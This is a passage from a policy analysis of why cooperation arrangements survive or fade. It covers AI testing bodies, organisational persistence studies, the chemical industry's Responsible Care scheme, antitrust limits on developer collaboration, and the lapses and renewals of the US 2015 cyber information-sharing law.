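If she is right, an AI testing body with few specialists could become dormant even if every party still supported it. Capable evaluators can find work at the companies whose models they test, so a government has to offer them good pay or influence over what happens next.

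A new name is weak evidence that an organisation has recovered. Gray found that stagnant organisations often rename themselves hoping to revive their work, and cooperation efforts in Central Asia changed form five times in about twenty years. A new name can also reflect a change of task, so observers have to check whether the work changed too.

### Changes of government

Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) identified 175 organisations that existed within US federal departments in 1923. Fifty years later, 148 of them, or about 85 per cent, were still there, which suggested that federal bodies are very hard to close.

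In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), David Lewis found that 62 per cent of federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had ended. Agencies were more likely to end when their opponents gained power.

Differences in study design explain some of the gap. Kaufman started with organisations that already existed in 1923, many of them decades old. Because he compared only two years, he also missed any organisation that began and ended between them. Lewis followed agencies from their creation, so he included those that failed young. His figure is therefore the better guide for new bodies such as CAISI.

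Opponents can also weaken an agency without closing it, and the agency would still count as surviving in data like Lewis's. CyberScoop's *Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same* reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lost about a third of its staff in the first year of Trump's second term. Trump had been hostile to the agency since 2020, when it contradicted his claims of widespread electoral fraud. Organisations that once went to it for help were turning to industry alliances, consultants or other governments.

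The 2024 testing agreements survived the same change of president, so turnover alone is not enough to make an arrangement fail. Turnover seems most dangerous when the newcomers object to the work itself, which they did not in that case.

### Success and fading attention

*The Volunteers* (1957), the sociologist David Sills's study of the American polio foundation, explains how an organisation can survive the success of its mission. Many of the foundation's volunteers valued the organisation and the people they worked with as well as the fight against polio. Sills expected the foundation to find another goal, and it adopted a broader programme the following year. His book is more persuasive than most case studies because he made the prediction before he knew the outcome.

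Paid staff have a more direct motive to keep an arrangement going, since they would lose their jobs if it closed. Political scientists who apply this idea to international organisations expect staff to keep finding new tasks. The Economic Community of West African States, for example, achieved little in its original task of freeing trade. According to Gray, it moved into security in 1990 and now has what many regard as Africa's most effective peacekeeping system.

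To take up a new goal, an organization needs people who want to continue, money, members who agree on the goal, and no rival already doing the work. The Y2K bodies had several possible new goals in computer security but closed anyway. Their end dates were set in advance and much of their staff came from other agencies, so few people depended on them staying open.

Attention can fade even when a problem remains unsolved. The economist Anthony Downs described this pattern in "Up and Down with Ecology" (1972), an essay about environmental concern in the United States. He divided it into five stages:

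1. Experts know about a problem, but the public pays little attention.
2. A dramatic event alarms people, who believe that society can solve the problem quickly.
3. They realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to pay.
4. Interest gradually declines, often as another problem enters the second stage.
5. The problem gets less attention than at its peak, but usually more than before the cycle began.

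The fifth stage matters most for cooperation. Downs thought agencies and programmes created during the alarm often continue after public interest fades. An early surge of attention can therefore have a lasting effect if officials use it to create a body with its own budget.

Downs argued from examples and didn't count issues systematically, so his essay doesn't show how many problems follow the cycle. The essay is also about the public's interest, and a few dozen specialists can run biological tests for years without that if somebody keeps paying them. Officials' attention may matter more than voters', and a single incident can shift it.

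### Voluntary promises without penalties

Canada's chemical producers' association created Responsible Care in 1985, the year after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American trade association took it up in 1988 and required its members to adopt codes on pollution and safety. In its early years the American programme had no outside inspection and no real penalty for companies that ignored the codes.

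Andrew King and Michael Lenox evaluated Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, in "Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions" (2000). They used the toxic emissions that plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996 to compare members with other chemical companies, allowing for plant size and type of business. Members tended to be dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began, and they then improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that such schemes are hard to keep effective without explicit penalties, because poor performers can benefit from a good programme's reputation without improving.

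Companies did not join at random, so the members might have improved even more slowly without the programme. The programme may also have pushed non-members to improve, in which case the comparison understates its effect. Reducing emissions was only one of its aims, and the association later required outside certification. Even so, the study gives strong reason not to treat membership as evidence of good conduct. The programme survived throughout the period when its members lagged behind non-members.

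Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a press report that OpenAI broke its commitment to give 20 per cent of its secured computing power to a team working on the control of very advanced AI. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024. Outsiders could not easily have checked whether OpenAI was keeping its promise, because they couldn't see how the company allocated its computing power.

A voluntary commitment is more credible if someone outside the company can tell whether the company has kept it, and if breaking it has consequences. These could include fines, customers refusing to buy an untested model, or a government announcing that a developer had withheld a model from testing. But harsh penalties could discourage companies from promising more than the minimum.

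### Antitrust law and cooperation between developers

Antitrust law may also limit what developers can promise one another. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that the risk of an investigation can deter competing developers from working together on safety, even when their fears have little legal basis. In 2024 Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on what the law allows.

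The antitrust risk depends on the kind of cooperation. Two developers that test each other's models or exchange accident reports can do so without competing less for customers. An agreement to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold is riskier, because competitors would be agreeing to restrict what they produce. Felstead also lists agreements to share computing power, develop common tests and set technical standards. He suggests clearer guidance from regulators and legal safe harbours modelled on existing frameworks for information sharing and joint research.

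Legal uncertainty has not prevented all safety cooperation between developers. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI evaluated each other's models and published the results, and Frontier Model Forum members have a voluntary agreement to share information. These examples weaken the claim that antitrust law blocks such cooperation in general, though they don't show which projects company lawyers turned down.

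Worries about antitrust law could even encourage developers to work through a government tester. An agency that tests several developers' models can use what it learns from one when it tests the next, without the companies having to deal with each other directly.

### The lapse of the 2015 cybersecurity law

A legal shield should make cooperation last longer by reducing the legal risk of cooperating. In the earlier example, suppose that this risk reduces a company's payoff from cooperating from 3 to 2.5. A shield that removed the risk would lower the threshold from 0.625 to 0.5. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 provides an unusual test, because its protections ended while cyber threats continued.

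The Act encouraged companies to share technical signs of cyberattacks with the government and one another. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) describes the main protections. The Act shields companies that share this information from certain antitrust and other liability, and exempts the information from disclosure under public-records laws. Companies keep their legal privilege and trade-secret protection, and agencies may use the information only for cybersecurity.

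Congress gave the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 a ten-year limit, and it expired on 30 September 2025, at the start of a government shutdown. Congress restored it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026, and it lapsed again for a few days. According to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), a law that Trump signed on 3 February extended it to 30 September 2026 and applied retroactively to the original expiry date. Another stopgap extended it to 11 December.

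Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) reports that the first lapse of CISA 2015 appears to have had a limited effect on information sharing, although some experts had expected it to be disastrous. Baker McKenzie (2025) quotes a former Defense Department adviser's prediction that sharing would "almost cease to exist overnight". The Record's *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says* (2025) reports that about a month later Nick Andersen, a senior official at the cybersecurity agency, said sharing was "holding steady" and credited relationships and operational need.

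The extreme prediction was therefore probably wrong, but the lapse was a mild test of it. Andersen gave no figures, and his agency had an interest in reassuring its partners. He also thought the Act was essential and worried about conversations with companies after the shutdown. Expiry did not make sharing illegal, and Mayer Brown (2025) points out that information companies had shared earlier was still protected. Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Threat Information-Sharing Law Lapses as Shutdown Begins* (2025) reports that the Department of Homeland Security promised to keep its sharing platform running. Within weeks, senators had also proposed retroactive protection, so companies could reasonably expect Congress to protect information they shared during the lapse.

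### Ten years with the shield in place

The years when the Act was in force are better evidence of whether legal protection is enough. *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, traces the use of a free government system for exchanging threat data automatically.

| Year | Participants | Threat indicators and defensive measures shared |
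|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Half the participants left between 2020 and 2021, although the protections had not changed. The volume of data fell by about 92 per cent the next year, mainly because one federal participant had stopped sharing. It recovered in 2024, mainly because one company joined and supplied 89 per cent of the public collection and 83 per cent of the federal one.

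The watchdog blames inadequate efforts to recruit and keep participants. It has little evidence of what participants thought, because only 10 of the 135 it approached gave feedback, all of them private organisations. The system is also just one way to share information, so some of those who left may have used other channels. The number of warnings shared may not show how useful the sharing was, since one detailed report about a new attack can be more useful than many routine warnings.

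These figures still show that legal protection alone doesn't keep an arrangement active. Participation might have fallen further without it, so the figures don't show that it is unnecessary. To measure its effect, researchers would need to compare what the same companies shared before and during a long lapse in protection that the companies didn't expect Congress to end. The agency's staff losses in 2025 would complicate even that comparison, since a company might share less because the agency had too few staff to respond.

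### How a popular law became a hostage

The Act's renewal is an example of issue linkage. The White House, industry and members of both parties supported a ten-year extension. Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the responsible Senate committee, blocked it because he wanted changes to address his concerns about free speech.

Supporters then attached short extensions to government funding bills. When Congress failed to agree on one of those bills in 2025, the Act lapsed with the government's funding. In January 2026 its renewal was part of a Homeland Security budget that many House Democrats opposed because it funded immigration enforcement. Attaching the extensions to funding bills also saved the Act, because Congress eventually had to pass those bills and Paul could not easily stop them. Otherwise, the lapse might have lasted much longer.

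By late 2026, the future of the cyber information-sharing law also had consequences for AI. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) quotes industry groups that said Gold Eagle, the Treasury's new clearinghouse for AI-related cybersecurity, depended on the law. The groups were lobbying for an extension, but they attributed this view to the administration.

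The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026), 35 business associations asked congressional leaders in November to keep that provision in the final bill. But The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes the bill's future as uncertain because of disputes over military spending and Iran, which are unrelated to sharing information about cyberattacks.

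### The factors and what would contradict them

These explanations overlap, and several could apply to the same arrangement. The table states each one as a claim about what happens when other conditions are similar, and gives a finding that would contradict it.

| Claim | Finding that would contradict it |
|---|---|
| Cooperation lasts longer when both sides expect the issue to continue. | The parties cooperate fully right up to an end date they have always known. |
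| Cooperation weakens when neither side can see whether the other is keeping its promises. | Access and effort stay high for years although neither side can check the other. |
| A credible threat of compulsion keeps companies in a voluntary arrangement. | Companies cooperate just as much after the threat has clearly gone. |
| Tying an arrangement to a more fragile issue makes it more likely to fail. | Cooperation continues unchanged after officials tie it to another issue and fall out over that issue. |
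| Money and effort already invested help an arrangement survive official neglect. | Companies drop a practice they have already paid for, although the danger remains and keeping it costs little. |
| Arrangements with a narrow purpose and few members are more fragile. | A two-party arrangement on one risk outlasts similar arrangements with broader purposes and more members. |
| A body stays active if it has capable staff with some freedom to act. | A body with such staff goes dormant while its task remains, or one without them stays productive. |
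| A change of government ends cooperation when the new leaders object to the work itself. | Leaders who object to the work leave its budget, staff and activity intact. |
| When attention moves elsewhere, work and access decline before the agreement ends. | Work and access hold steady long after officials have turned to another risk. |
| A body with permanent staff and loyal supporters looks for a new goal once it meets its first. | Such a body closes on completion without trying to find one. |
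| Voluntary promises have little effect without outside checks and a cost for breaking them. | Members of an unchecked scheme improve more than similar companies outside it. |
| A legal shield increases the information that companies share. | Companies share as much during a long lapse that they don't expect lawmakers to repair. |
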